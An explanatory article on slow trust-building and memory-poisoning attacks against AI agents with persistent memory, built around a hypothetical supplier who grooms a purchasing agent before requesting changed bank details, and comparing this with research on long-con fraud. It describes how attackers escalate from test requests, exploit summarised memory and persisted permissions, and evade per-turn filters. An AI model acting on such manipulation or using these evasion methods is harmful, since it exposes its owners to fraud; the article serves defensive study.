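# Slow trust-building attacks on AI agents with memory, and what research on long-con fraud says about detecting them

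## What is a slow trust-building attack on an AI agent?

A slow trust-building attack on an AI agent is a fraud in which someone behaves well towards the agent for weeks, builds a good record in its memory, and only then asks for what they wanted from the start. It is a version of the long con, an old fraud against people in which the swindler builds a relationship for weeks or months before taking anything of value. The attack depends on memory, because past good behaviour does little to help the attacker if the agent forgets everything when a conversation ends.

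In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an AI purchasing agent to read suppliers' emails, check invoices against orders and prepare payments. In the first week, a man named Holm writes from the company's hinge supplier to point out an invoicing error that would have cost the furniture maker money. In the second week, he mentions in passing that he is the supplier's finance director. He replies quickly, what he says about delivery dates turns out to be right, and the agent comes to describe him as reliable in its notes. In the fourth week, he makes a small request, for a copy of the payment schedule, and the agent sends it. In the sixth week, he writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the agent to update the account details before Friday's payments go out.

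The agent sees the same emails whether Holm was an impostor from the start, a real employee who has turned dishonest, or a stranger who took over a real employee's mailbox.

The purchasing agent is a persistent agent, meaning it uses tools on someone's behalf and keeps a memory from one session to the next. Its owner, the party it acts for, is the furniture maker. One email from Holm and the agent's reply make up a turn. A session is one continuous conversation or task, after which the system clears the agent's working context. If the agent handles each working day's mail in a new session, it has been through nearly thirty sessions by the sixth week, and it sees nothing of Holm's earlier emails except what its memory supplies. The payment schedule was a test request, a low-risk request that shows whether the target complies. The change of bank details is the exploitation request, the one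 Holm built trust to make.

This kind of memory is now common. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many past chats and has to work for hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI introduced the first version in April 2025 and a more capable one in June 2026. Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March, when ChatGPT's free plan already had memory, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini has memory too. These are mostly chat assistants. More relevant here, Anthropic gave Claude's chat and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, a single shared memory in August, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. That memory is on by default on personal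 plans and, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026. These sources don't show how many agents can pay invoices, but they do show that a mass-market product now combines memory with the ability to act.

### How a remark becomes a fact

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory system as $(S, W, R)$. $S$ is the store, $W$ is a write function that turns the current context into a memory update, and $R$ is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. The agent's next action depends partly on what $R$ returns.

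An agent can save something to memory without being told to. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, model an office email agent much like the furniture maker's. When a message arrives, the agent handles it and then stores it as a summary, a set of extracted facts, a record of steps that worked, or the verbatim text, depending on the design. Dash and colleagues list four things that can trigger a save: an explicit instruction to remember, a standing policy to keep whatever seems relevant, a compaction step when the context fills up or the session ends, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model chooses what to store, so a helpful and frequent correspondent will probably end up in memory without trying to.

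The agent retrieves a memory when a later task resembles it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, searches its memory when the agent calls a search tool, while the rival system HERMES loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session. Under either design, Holm's email about the new bank can bring up the entry on Holm. The model reads the two together and picks an action, so a request that would look odd from a stranger comes with a note that reads "finance director at the hinge supplier, reliable". Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from.

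But Holm only *said* he was the finance director. A summary can drop "he says he is" to save space without seeming to lose any content. To measure how often this happens, Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, planted a tentative remark about a promotion for a fictional employee, Alice, in ten conversations and passed them through two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both rewrote the remark every time as a flat statement that Alice had administrator clearance. A control system that stored each turn word for word never did.

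Kwon then gave five models various wordings of the same false claim and had them decide access requests. When the claim was stated as plain fact, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests, and adding a forged attribution to a "system of record" did not change that figure. When the wording was "probably an admin", two models granted nothing and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. The scenarios were small and hand-built, the same model did all the extracting, and stronger models have since appeared, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages. The rewriting can also happen without an attacker. When Alice really had been promoted but a later session, which the memory never saw, revoked the promotion, both products still stored it as a plain fact. OpenAI advertises a similar but benign change, in which "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to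 Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. Most planned trips do happen, so the revision will usually be right.

What the summary loses is provenance, a record of who supplied a piece of information and how far that source was entitled to be believed. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how a suggestion on an outside web page can come out of consolidation labelled as the user's own workflow. In one of their test sets, memory writers gave outside content this kind of false standing in at least 96% of cases, though the writers were small models with no instruction to track sources. Their remedy is a rule that a summary may preserve information but may not promote it. For a claim $q$ in a memory $m$, supported by observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$,

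$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min_i \, \mathrm{auth}(o_i),$$

so the claim carries no more authority than the least authoritative source behind it, unless the platform has recorded a specific event, such as a confirmation by the user, that raises it. Under that rule "finance director" could never weigh more than an outsider's email, however often the agent re-summarised it.

Keeping to the rule depends partly on whether the memory system preserves a record of where each entry came from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that when one team's system merged entries, it rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if an entry never had a source attached, a later check can examine only its wording. Owners may also have trouble tracing an entry by hand. According to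 Anthropic, Claude's memory entries remain after the conversation that produced them is deleted, and *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's users cannot see everything its memory holds.

### Who can mount the attack

Holm is an outside correspondent who needs only an address that the agent reads. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social engineering against agents, formally defines this kind of attacker. The attacker knows some of the user's personal information and converses with the agent over several turns, only through outside message channels. He cannot alter the agent's instructions or insert text into the output of its tools. He succeeds if the agent's own tool calls lose money or leak sensitive information. The definition fits Holm, except that the benchmark's attackers move from small sums to large ones within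 a single conversation, while Holm takes six weeks.

The weeks matter partly because the attacker learns from the correspondence. Torres and colleagues distinguish between strangers and people with a working relationship, including vendors. Strangers have to rely on company websites and networking profiles, while people with a working relationship know the colleagues' names and current projects, so they can write more convincing messages. A stranger who keeps up a correspondence for long enough learns much of what a vendor knows.

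An attacker with a user account has more direct access to the agent. They might be a customer who keeps returning to a support agent, or an employee who shares an office assistant with the finance department. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks working on live agents with email, chat and memory files. They call anyone who deals with an agent without administrative authority over it a "non-owner", and caution that "Displayed identity should not be conflated with verified authority." Even when an account proves that the same person came back, that person may not be entitled to what they ask for. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who act as users, and cases where several users share one memory, so their measurements do not cover this route.

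The attacker can also be another agent. Agents already meet one another in large numbers. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an agent that posts a true statement about its own user's preference. A second agent reads the post and records the preference as its own user's. A filter that looks for false statements would miss this, because the post is true and the error arises in the second agent's memory.

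### Where the attacker's progress accumulates

The agent's working context starts afresh each session, so whatever Holm has gained must persist somewhere else. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) centres its account of attacks that span sessions on this point, and the places it lists include more than the agent's memory.

The agent's memory is still the obvious place to store that trust, and product rules only partly restrict what it can hold. Anthropic bars financial account numbers from Claude's memory even when the user asks to save them, which would keep out Holm's new bank details. But the same rules would allow a note that Holm is dependable, because the memory is meant to include information about the people in a user's working life.

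An attacker's progress can also be stored in the permissions and records that the agent changes through its tools. Suppose that in week three the agent adds Holm to the list of approved contacts. That entry is now in the supplier database, probably with no link to the email that prompted it, and clearing the agent's memory would not remove it. Azarafrooz gives database rows, shared files and scheduled jobs as examples. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a more serious one, in which an attack changes a setting so that the agent runs commands automatically instead of asking the user first. The agent reloads its configuration file at every start, so the change applies to every later session.

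An attacker can also exploit the habits of the people who supervise the agent. The clerk who signs off payments has by now seen Holm's name on a dozen requests, all of them fine. Azarafrooz includes human reviewers among the things that build up state across sessions, and his benchmark contains a long run of harmless approvals followed by one more request to approve. He treats that pattern as an honest case that a detector should not flag, because ordinary office work looks the same. Technical safeguards often stop at human approval, so a patient attacker may find the clerk a better target than the agent. The scheme that Xu and colleagues propose, for example, allows a high-risk action once the user has confirmed it, and their main threat model does not cover an attacker manipulating the user into a real confirmation.

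### Two neighbouring attacks

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document, web page or email, and an agent that reads it during another task treats it as a command. The attack either works immediately or fails. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says the effect typically disappears when the conversation ends.

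Memory poisoning lasts longer because the attacker places false or hostile content in the agent's memory, where it can affect later sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this with an exposure session, in which the agent reads the hostile text, and a separate trigger session, in which only the memory of it remains. In an example from Torres and colleagues, an email gives a false new address for one of the owner's colleagues, and the agent saves it. When the owner later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. One successful write to memory is enough, and about half of the attempts by Dash and colleagues achieved one. The attacker needs no history with the agent and never has to send another message.

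An attack like Holm's can include memory poisoning, such as his false job title, but most of it doesn't depend on the title. He did catch the invoicing error, and his delivery dates were right. An auditor could check each of the agent's other notes and find them all true. The agent's mistake is to infer from Holm's good conduct in small matters that it can trust him with a large one, and no entry in its memory contains that inference. This makes the slow attack harder to find by searching memory for bad content, but the attack also takes more work, since someone has to spend six weeks on it.

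### Per-turn checks and stateful monitors

Many deployed safeguards are per-turn checks, filters that judge each message or action without any record of earlier ones. Such a filter might check whether an email contains a hidden command, or whether a proposed action would send out a password. Holm's correction of the invoice passes, as it should, and so does the remark about his job. A strict filter might stop his request to change bank details, but honest suppliers change banks too, and a filter that reads only this email cannot detect that the sender was unknown to the company six weeks ago. Azarafrooz argues that filters of this kind cannot detect an attack that exists only in the sequence. Some checks read a whole session before judging it, which helps against an attacker who escalates within one conversation, but Holm spreads his requests over many.

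A stateful monitor keeps information across turns or sessions and evaluates the whole sequence. It could consider Holm's claimed title, the payment schedule and the new account number together, and check whether anyone had ever confirmed the title through a channel Holm does not control. It would also see the same sequence from honest suppliers who introduced themselves, asked when they would be paid and later changed banks.

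## How does advance-fee fraud escalate its demands and choose its targets?

Holm asked for the payment schedule two weeks before he asked the agent to change the bank details. Advance-fee fraud also starts with a small request and moves to a larger one. The fraudster promises a large sum of money that does not exist, such as a lottery prize or a share of a hidden fortune, and asks the victim to pay a fee to release it.

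### The fee ladder

Suppose a retired teacher gets a letter saying she has won $400,000 in a foreign lottery and must pay a $150 processing fee to claim it. She pays. A week later the organiser writes that a tax office is holding the transfer until she pays a $600 clearance charge. She pays that too, and then a bank wants $2,400 for a certificate. Each payment leads to a new obstacle and a larger fee, until she runs out of money, stops believing the story or listens to someone who tells her to stop.

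Every fee looks small next to the prize. If she thinks the prize $V$ is real with probability $p$, then paying a fee $f$ looks worthwhile whenever

$$pV > f.$$

The first fee seems worth paying if $p$ exceeds about 1 in 2,700, and the third if it exceeds about 1 in 170. She could therefore think the letter is very probably a fraud and still decide to pay. She mistakenly treats each fee as the last one, so she never weighs the total, which has no upper limit. Each new fee should also lower her estimate of $p$, because an organiser who really held $400,000 for her could deduct the charge from it.

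### Why victims keep paying

Some victims do reason this way. Lea, Fischer and Evans, psychologists at the University of Exeter, interviewed 25 people who had lost money to scams, including lotteries, prize draws and get-rich-quick schemes. Their report, *The psychology of scams* (2009), was written for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British consumer regulator. Some interviewees had suspected something was wrong but paid anyway, which the researchers call a "long-odds gamble". One man sent £12 towards a promised £5,800, although he knew he wouldn't get the money, because £12 was "quite a small risk" compared with the prize. He would have needed about a 1 in 480 chance of winning to break even on average, but he had no chance.

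Victims also continue because of the sunk cost effect, in which people treat money they have already paid as a reason to pay more, even though nothing they do now can recover it. Interviewees talked about throwing good money after bad. For one victim, hope seems to have mattered as much as the money. His wife said that he wanted to make a second payment because the scam had built up his hopes and he was "scared of them being dashed".

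Victims also became committed through steps that took almost no effort. One interviewee would never have accepted a great offer from a stranger on the phone, but had signed up for something and then called with questions over two or three months, and someone had answered them each time. This is the closest case in the interviews to Holm's method, since the scammers earned trust by being helpful for weeks.

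Many victims kept their decision from the people most likely to stop them. One woman didn't tell her husband because she expected him to call her a fool. Another victim did check the scammers' claims, but on a website they had recommended, where everything matched what they had said on the phone. The check failed because the scammers had chosen the channel. Out-of-band verification means checking a claim through a channel that the person making it does not control.

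In the Office of Fair Trading questionnaires, victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did, though this may only be because non-victims often throw such letters away unread. People with experience of real lotteries or investments also seemed more likely to fall for the fraudulent versions, probably because they were too confident that they could spot a fake.

All this evidence comes from people explaining their own behaviour after they had lost money. They were volunteers who had answered advertisements, complained about a scam or filled in an earlier questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that such interviews can't establish cause and effect. That requires experiments, and social psychologists have run many on the idea that a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one later.

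### A small request first

The technique is called foot-in-the-door, and the classic experiments on it are by Freedman and Fraser (1966). In the first, a caller from a supposed consumer group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had received the first call, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of a control group that heard only the second request.

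The researchers also tested whether familiarity alone could explain the result. In the first call, some women only heard about the organisation, and 28% of them later agreed to the visit. Others agreed to answer questions that the caller never asked, and 33% of them later agreed to the visit. Most of the effect appeared only when the women had actually done the small favour.

In the second experiment, a researcher asked residents to put a huge, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front garden. Fewer than 20% agreed when this was the only request. Among those whom another researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a three-inch road-safety sign, 76% agreed to the large one. When the first request involved a petition or a different cause, about 47% did. Because a different person made the second request, trust in a familiar person can't explain the increase. Holm's victim also trusts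 him, so foot-in-the-door can account for only part of what Holm gains.

*The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close reading of Freedman and Fraser's 1966 paper, notes that the percentages include people who refused the small request. About a third of the women refused the soap survey, and none of them later agreed to the home visit. The researchers were right to count these women, since otherwise they would have compared only cooperative women with a control group that also included uncooperative ones.

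A fraudster would drop anyone who refused the first request. About 79% of the women who agreed to the survey also agreed to the visit. That rate reflects both influence and sorting, because the survey request had already removed the least cooperative third. If we assume that this third would have refused the visit anyway, the remaining women would have agreed to it about 33% of the time with no earlier request. Sorting then explains the rise from 22% to 33%, and influence explains the rise from 33% to 79%. These numbers are rough because each group had only about forty women. Still, a test request is useful to an attacker even if it changes nobody's mind, because he learns who is worth more effort.

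Later researchers found a smaller effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the experiments then available and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 37 results from experiments in which both requests were for help with something worthwhile. They found a standardised difference of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). Under a standard conversion, these estimates would raise Freedman and Fraser's 22% to about 35% and 39%, well short of 53%. Even the newer estimate may be too high, because one of the checks by Ferguson and colleagues suggested that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished, though another found no sign of this.

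Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original foot-in-the-door procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that nobody has matched the original effect size. The request itself may be part of the reason, since people are probably warier now of letting a group of strangers into their homes.

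The laboratory effect also may not apply to the fee ladder at all. Dillard and his co-authors found that it needed a prosocial topic, such as a charity, and that it depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful, and a reward weakens this effect by giving them another reason for what they did. The retired teacher has a very large incentive, the hope of $400,000, and is not paying to support a good cause. Foot-in-the-door fits better where the fraudster poses as an orphan who needs help, as some do. For a lottery scam, I think the long-odds gamble and the sunk costs explain more, although the only evidence for them is what victims said.

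The delay between the two requests made no difference to the strength of the foot-in-the-door effect, so a fraudster who waits several weeks after the first favour shouldn't lose the benefit of it.

### A large request first

Door-in-the-face reverses the order. The requester first asks for something so large that the other person refuses, then asks for the smaller thing he wanted all along. Cialdini and colleagues tested the technique in 1975 and explained it by reciprocity. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they owe one in return. In a series of rising fees, a fraudster could demand $2,400 and, when the victim refuses, offer to settle for $600. One victim in the Office of Fair Trading interviews similarly described scammers who "were being nice" and allowed a little longer after the deadline had supposedly passed.

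This technique has a better replication record, though a short one. Researchers put the 1975 requests to 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus and got almost the same pattern of results, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication.

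The average effect of door-in-the-face is about as small as that of foot-in-the-door, with a correlation of 0.15 in the 1984 analysis. It also appeared only when the second request followed soon after the first. The technique is therefore useful for haggling over a fee in one conversation, but of little help to someone like Holm, whose requests are weeks apart. These findings don't establish whether either technique works on a language model, because the explanations for both depend on how people see themselves and what they feel they owe.

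### Why the story is so implausible

A fraudster wastes his time if he escalates his demands on someone who won't end up paying. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, uses this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. Of the emails on one website that collects them, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, so a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would name almost any other place.

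Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the scammer wants to avoid replies from people who won't pay. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes hours, and someone who writes back for weeks before becoming suspicious at the last step wastes much of that time. An absurd story makes sceptical people delete the email at once, so most of those who reply are people who might pay.

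The argument rests on a simple model. Let $d$ be the share of people who would eventually pay, $G$ the net gain from each of them, and $C$ the cost of a conversation with someone who never pays. Following up everyone is profitable only if

$$dG > (1-d)C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

With an illustrative gain of $2,000 per victim and cost of $20 per attempt, the fraud is profitable only if more than about 1% of the people targeted are willing to pay. If the cost falls to 20 cents, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

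Most fraudsters can do better than following up everyone, because they can see who looks promising. If a fraudster pursues a share $t$ of the people who would pay and a share $f$ of those who wouldn't, his expected return from $N$ people is

$$N\,[\,d\,t\,G-(1-d)\,f\,C\,].$$

When he lowers his standards, both $t$ and $f$ go up. He should keep lowering them until the next few people he adds cost as much as they bring in, which happens when

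$$\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta f}=\frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{C}{G}.$$

If payers are rare or conversations are expensive, the fraudster should pursue only the most promising people. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost. When the share of payers falls from 10% to 1%, the fraudster finds about 1/24 as many victims, because he also has to leave most of the remaining payers alone.

The table below applies the same equations to the illustrative costs. It assumes that one person in a thousand would pay and that the fraudster ranks a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time, as in one of Herley's examples.

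| Cost of a wasted conversation | Share of payers needed to profit from following up everyone | Payers he pursues | Non-payers he pursues | Wasted conversations per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | about 1% | 36% | 1.5% | about 15,000 |
| $0.20 | about 0.01% | 99% | 64% | about 640,000 |

If pursuing each person costs the scammer $20, he drops nearly two-thirds of the people who would have paid. If it costs 20 cents, he pursues almost all of them, along with most of the people who will never pay.

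The model is a plausible but untested explanation of the Nigerian story. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may copy the Nigerian story because it is cheap and once worked, while a few better-funded scammers make more money with other stories. Herley also describes the people who reply as the most gullible, which is hard to reconcile with the thoughtful and sometimes knowledgeable victims in the British study. Neither objection undermines the profit condition, which requires only that some people will pay and many won't.

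### When conversation is nearly free

If the model is right, a scammer who used an AI system to write his messages would need less filtering. He could open with a believable story, accept replies from sceptical people and lose very little when they gave up. Holm opens this way. His first email filters out almost nobody, because a purchasing department has every reason to answer a supplier who points out a billing error. The 20 cents is an assumed figure, and the real saving depends on how much of a scam's labour is conversation.

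Cheaper messages also let an attacker spend longer on each target. If each message costs a hundredth as much, he can send each target a hundred times as many for the same money. He can also survive a longer run of failures. Herley considers a fraudster who expects about one victim per thousand conversations, which gives him a 37% chance of finding none in his first thousand. That run would cost him $20,000 at $20 per conversation, which might put him out of business, but only $200 at 20 cents per conversation.

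One defence becomes weaker for the same reason. Herley proposes adding fake targets who reply but never pay, as hobbyist scam-baiters already do. With the figures above, if each conversation costs $20, following up everyone would become unprofitable once decoys reduced the share of payers below 1%. At 20 cents, defenders would have to reduce that share below 0.01%. This would take roughly a hundred times as many decoys, though AI could make the decoys cheaper too.

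Herley's model leaves out several things that matter for a slow attack. It assigns the same cost, $C$, to every failed conversation, whereas a target who drops out after two emails costs far less than one who drops out in the sixth week. It also treats $d$, the share of people who would pay, as fixed. If weeks of good behaviour win over people who would have refused a quick request, then patience raises $d$ as well as $C$, and the model gives no way to work out which effect is larger. The model assumes that the attacker knows $d$ and $G$, which in practice he has to learn by trial and error, and that he faces no real risk of arrest. It also ignores rival scammers, who would leave him fewer victims.

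Collecting the money can still be expensive even when talking to targets is cheap. Herley notes that emptying stolen bank accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who move the money on. A scammer who can correspond with 640,000 people for pennies may still need mules for every payment he receives.

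## How do romance and investment scammers build trust before they ask for money?

Romance and investment scammers often wait weeks or months before they ask for anything, whereas the retired teacher learned of her prize and the $150 fee in the same letter. The scammers use that time for grooming, the deliberate building of trust and dependence so that a target later accepts what they would have refused at first. Holm's six weeks of helpful emails are an example of grooming in an office setting.

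In a traditional romance scam, the fraudster poses as a loving partner on a dating site and then claims to need money for an emergency. In a newer kind, the supposed partner or friend seems to have grown rich from cryptocurrency and offers to teach the victim to invest, and the victim then puts money into a fake trading platform. The common name for this, "pig butchering", comes from a Chinese phrase about fattening a pig before slaughter. Many researchers avoid the name because it insults the victims, and some say "romance baiting" instead.

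### Whitty's seven stages

Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, divided the romance scam into seven stages after interviewing 20 victims, nearly all of whom lived in Britain. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years, and 16 of the victims had lost between £300 and £240,000.

In the first stage of the scam, the victim joins a dating site to look for an ideal partner. In the second, they find a profile that seems to describe one. The scammers used stolen photographs in these profiles. In profiles aimed at women, the invented man always held a position of authority, such as an army general or a successful businessman.

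The third stage, grooming, determined who would lose money. Ordinary online daters usually meet within weeks to check whether the person matches the profile, but the scammer claims to live or work abroad, which explains why they can't meet. The two instead exchange messages every morning and evening until the conversation is part of the victim's routine. Victims told the scammers secrets they had kept from earlier partners and reread the scammers' messages between conversations.

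In stage four, which Whitty calls the sting, the scammer asks for money. In most of her cases he used the foot-in-the-door technique, asking first for a gift or a small sum and then for more. In others he began with a crisis, such as a car accident on the way to the airport. In stage five he continues the scam with new crises or a long series of small requests. If the victim refuses, he may accept less. One scammer asked for £2,000 for an air fare and accepted half. The payments stop when the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth, usually from the police.

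The last two stages affect only some victims. In stage six, which occurred in a few cases when the money had run out, the scammer pressed the victim for intimate recordings and sometimes used them for blackmail. Stage seven is another fraud against the same person. Someone posing as a police officer may offer to release the stolen money for a fee, or the scammer may confess and say that he has really fallen in love.

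Many victims asked for proof and received boarding passes, official-looking letters and news from the country where the partner claimed to be. All of it came from the scammer, so none of it was out-of-band verification. The scammers also invented lawyers and diplomats to support the story. One woman came to think of one of these diplomats as a friend, and she kept paying partly because they seemed to be working together to help her partner.

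Whitty's participants were recalling these events, sometimes several years later, and nearly all knew by then that the relationship had been a fraud. That knowledge could make a confused series of messages look more like a plan. The police introduced some participants and others volunteered, so they may not be typical of victims. The interviews are good evidence that scammers use these methods, but they can't show how often.

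### Test requests and second attempts

Near the end of grooming, the scammer may test the victim by asking for a gift. If the victim sends one, he moves on to money, as Holm did after the agent sent him the payment schedule.

Whitty says only that a scammer "might" make this test request, and she doesn't count how many did, but at least one didn't. A woman she calls Fiona had been talking to a man for about a month when he sent a desperate plea for help, and she parted with more than £90,000 over a weekend. He had never asked her for anything before. Earlier, while they were planning a life together in France, he had asked how much money she had, and she had told him. Her answer may have been as useful to him as a gift, since it showed both how much she could pay and how far she trusted him.

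When a victim refused to pay and tried to leave, the scammer often went back to grooming and asked again once the victim seemed ready. This didn't always work. One man started asking questions when the story became too much for him. The scammer grew aggressive and accused him of not caring, and the man left without losing any money.

Gentler persuasion can be more effective. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues quote a victim who refused to invest for a long time because it seemed risky. The scammer learned from the refusal which objection he needed to overcome. He praised the victim's caution and apologised for any discomfort. He then asked for help managing his own account, and said the victim could decide how much to invest. Eventually the victim gave in.

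Another of Whitty's participants shows how much a scammer's patience might matter. He broke off contact with one scammer after two weeks, when she said she was on a business trip to Nigeria and needed money. He had lost nothing and seemed able to recognise a scam. But during the interview, it became clear that a second scammer, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. She had waited more than a year before asking for money, so he believed the relationship was genuine.

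Whitty concludes that the more skilful the grooming, the more likely the victim is to believe it. This case involves only one man, and his scammers differed in more than patience. One mentioned Nigeria, which, as Herley pointed out, many people associate with fraud. Still, knowing about this kind of scam didn't protect him from someone he had trusted for a year.

### How scam companies divide the work

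Victims see only their own side of the conversation. For a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews.

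The scam has three stages, called the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers at the scam company send huge numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have texted the wrong number. In the line, they spend weeks or months building trust with the people who reply. In the sinker, the company leads the victim to a fake investment platform and takes the money.

Scammers start screening targets in the first few conversations. One former worker had to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. In Herley's account, an absurd first email drives away people who won't pay. These companies instead open with a believable message and filter people during the conversation, which takes more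 labour but doesn't put off careful people at the start.

Once a valuable target trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over. Gressel and colleagues say in one place that all 145 insiders described this hand-over and in another that 127 did, but either number suggests it is normal practice. Two workers said they passed on the account itself, so the victim presumably sees the same name and chat history. The victim trusts the account, so whoever controls it can use that trust. Similarly, the person who asks for new bank details in Holm's name need not be the one who found the invoicing error.

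In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line, the stages in which scammers build trust through conversation. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and the technical systems. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts and staffing data for that single division, so other companies may divide the work differently.

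The companies also spend money to build trust. Victims make small profits on the fake platform at first and can often withdraw them, so a cautious person who tests the platform with a small withdrawal gets a real payment. Later withdrawals fail, and the company demands fees to release the funds. Holm's correction of the invoice has the same effect as that early payment. It gives the furniture maker a real benefit, which makes the later request easier to believe.

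### What the training manuals teach

*Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses 26 leaked scam manuals from public Telegram channels. Its model also has three stages (hunting, raising and killing), which correspond roughly to the hook, the line and the sinker. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole scam instruct workers to find out the target's age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Most of these details help a scammer estimate how much money the target has.

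The researchers then matched the tactics in each stage to seven theories from psychology and communication. During hunting, the worker presents a carefully designed character, as impression management theory describes. He also reveals personal details gradually so that the target will do the same. Social penetration theory describes this process and compares growing closer to peeling an onion, a comparison one manual also uses.

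Raising is the longest stage. The worker gives the victim reliable attention and affection and talks about a future together. Asyalı and colleagues connect these tactics with attachment theory, with a theory of love based on intimacy, passion and commitment, and with interdependence theory, which concerns couples whose goals have become linked. If the victim doesn't want romance, some manuals have the worker talk about family life and show concern for the victim's children instead.

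In the killing stage, the worker presents the investment as a personal achievement. The worker tells victims that the decision is their own and arranges small successes to make them feel competent. The researchers explain this with Maslow's hierarchy of needs and with self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel independent, capable and connected to others. Victims of traditional romance scams know that the money is for someone else, but because investment victims believe it will benefit them, they may not feel that they are being asked for money.

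The theories describe the manuals well, but the researchers chose the seven that fitted best from 38, so the match can't show which tactics persuade people. Some manuals do use psychology deliberately, and one names Maslow's hierarchy. Workers may not have followed the manuals' instructions. The manuals had no reliable creation dates, and most were for use on Chinese victims. The researchers relied largely on machine translation, though a native speaker checked important passages. Asyalı and colleagues mention small test requests before the investment stage, but they cite Whitty's work for this, so their paper doesn't independently confirm her finding.

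### A scam recorded as it happened

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, recorded scammers' messages directly instead of relying on people's memories of them. Their system, CHATTERBOX, is a honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers so that researchers can study them. It runs social media accounts for invented people, and when scammers write to these accounts, a language model writes the replies under human supervision.

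In one pilot conversation, a scammer posing as a Ukrainian beautician talked to "Jason", supposedly a 53-year-old software engineer. The conversation lasted 28 days.

| Day | What the scammer did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Greeted Jason on the social network Truth Social and praised his posts |
| 0–5 | Asked about his age, job and routine, and sent a selfie |
| 5 | Asked to move to WhatsApp or Telegram, in the 12th message of the conversation |
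| 5–10 | Checked in every day and chatted about meals and exercise, then brought up Bitcoin and offered to teach him to invest |
| 10–12 | Brought up Bitcoin again and asked about his account at a cryptocurrency exchange |
| 12 | Pushed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store |
| By 28 | Said she was very worried about him, after he had neither installed the app nor said that he would |

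The scammer brought up investing gradually. She shared a link to a Bitcoin magazine and asked whether Jason had heard of it, and only later talked about her family's expertise. When she asked about his exchange account, he said he had a little over $300 in bitcoin. Her question resembles a test request, since it was easy to answer and showed how open he would be about money. Her push for him to install the app was the first step that could have led directly to a loss.

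Jason may have made the scam go faster than usual. He showed interest in investing and asked questions about it because the researchers wanted to see what the scammer would do next. A more reluctant target might have taken longer to reach the app, or the scammer might have given up.

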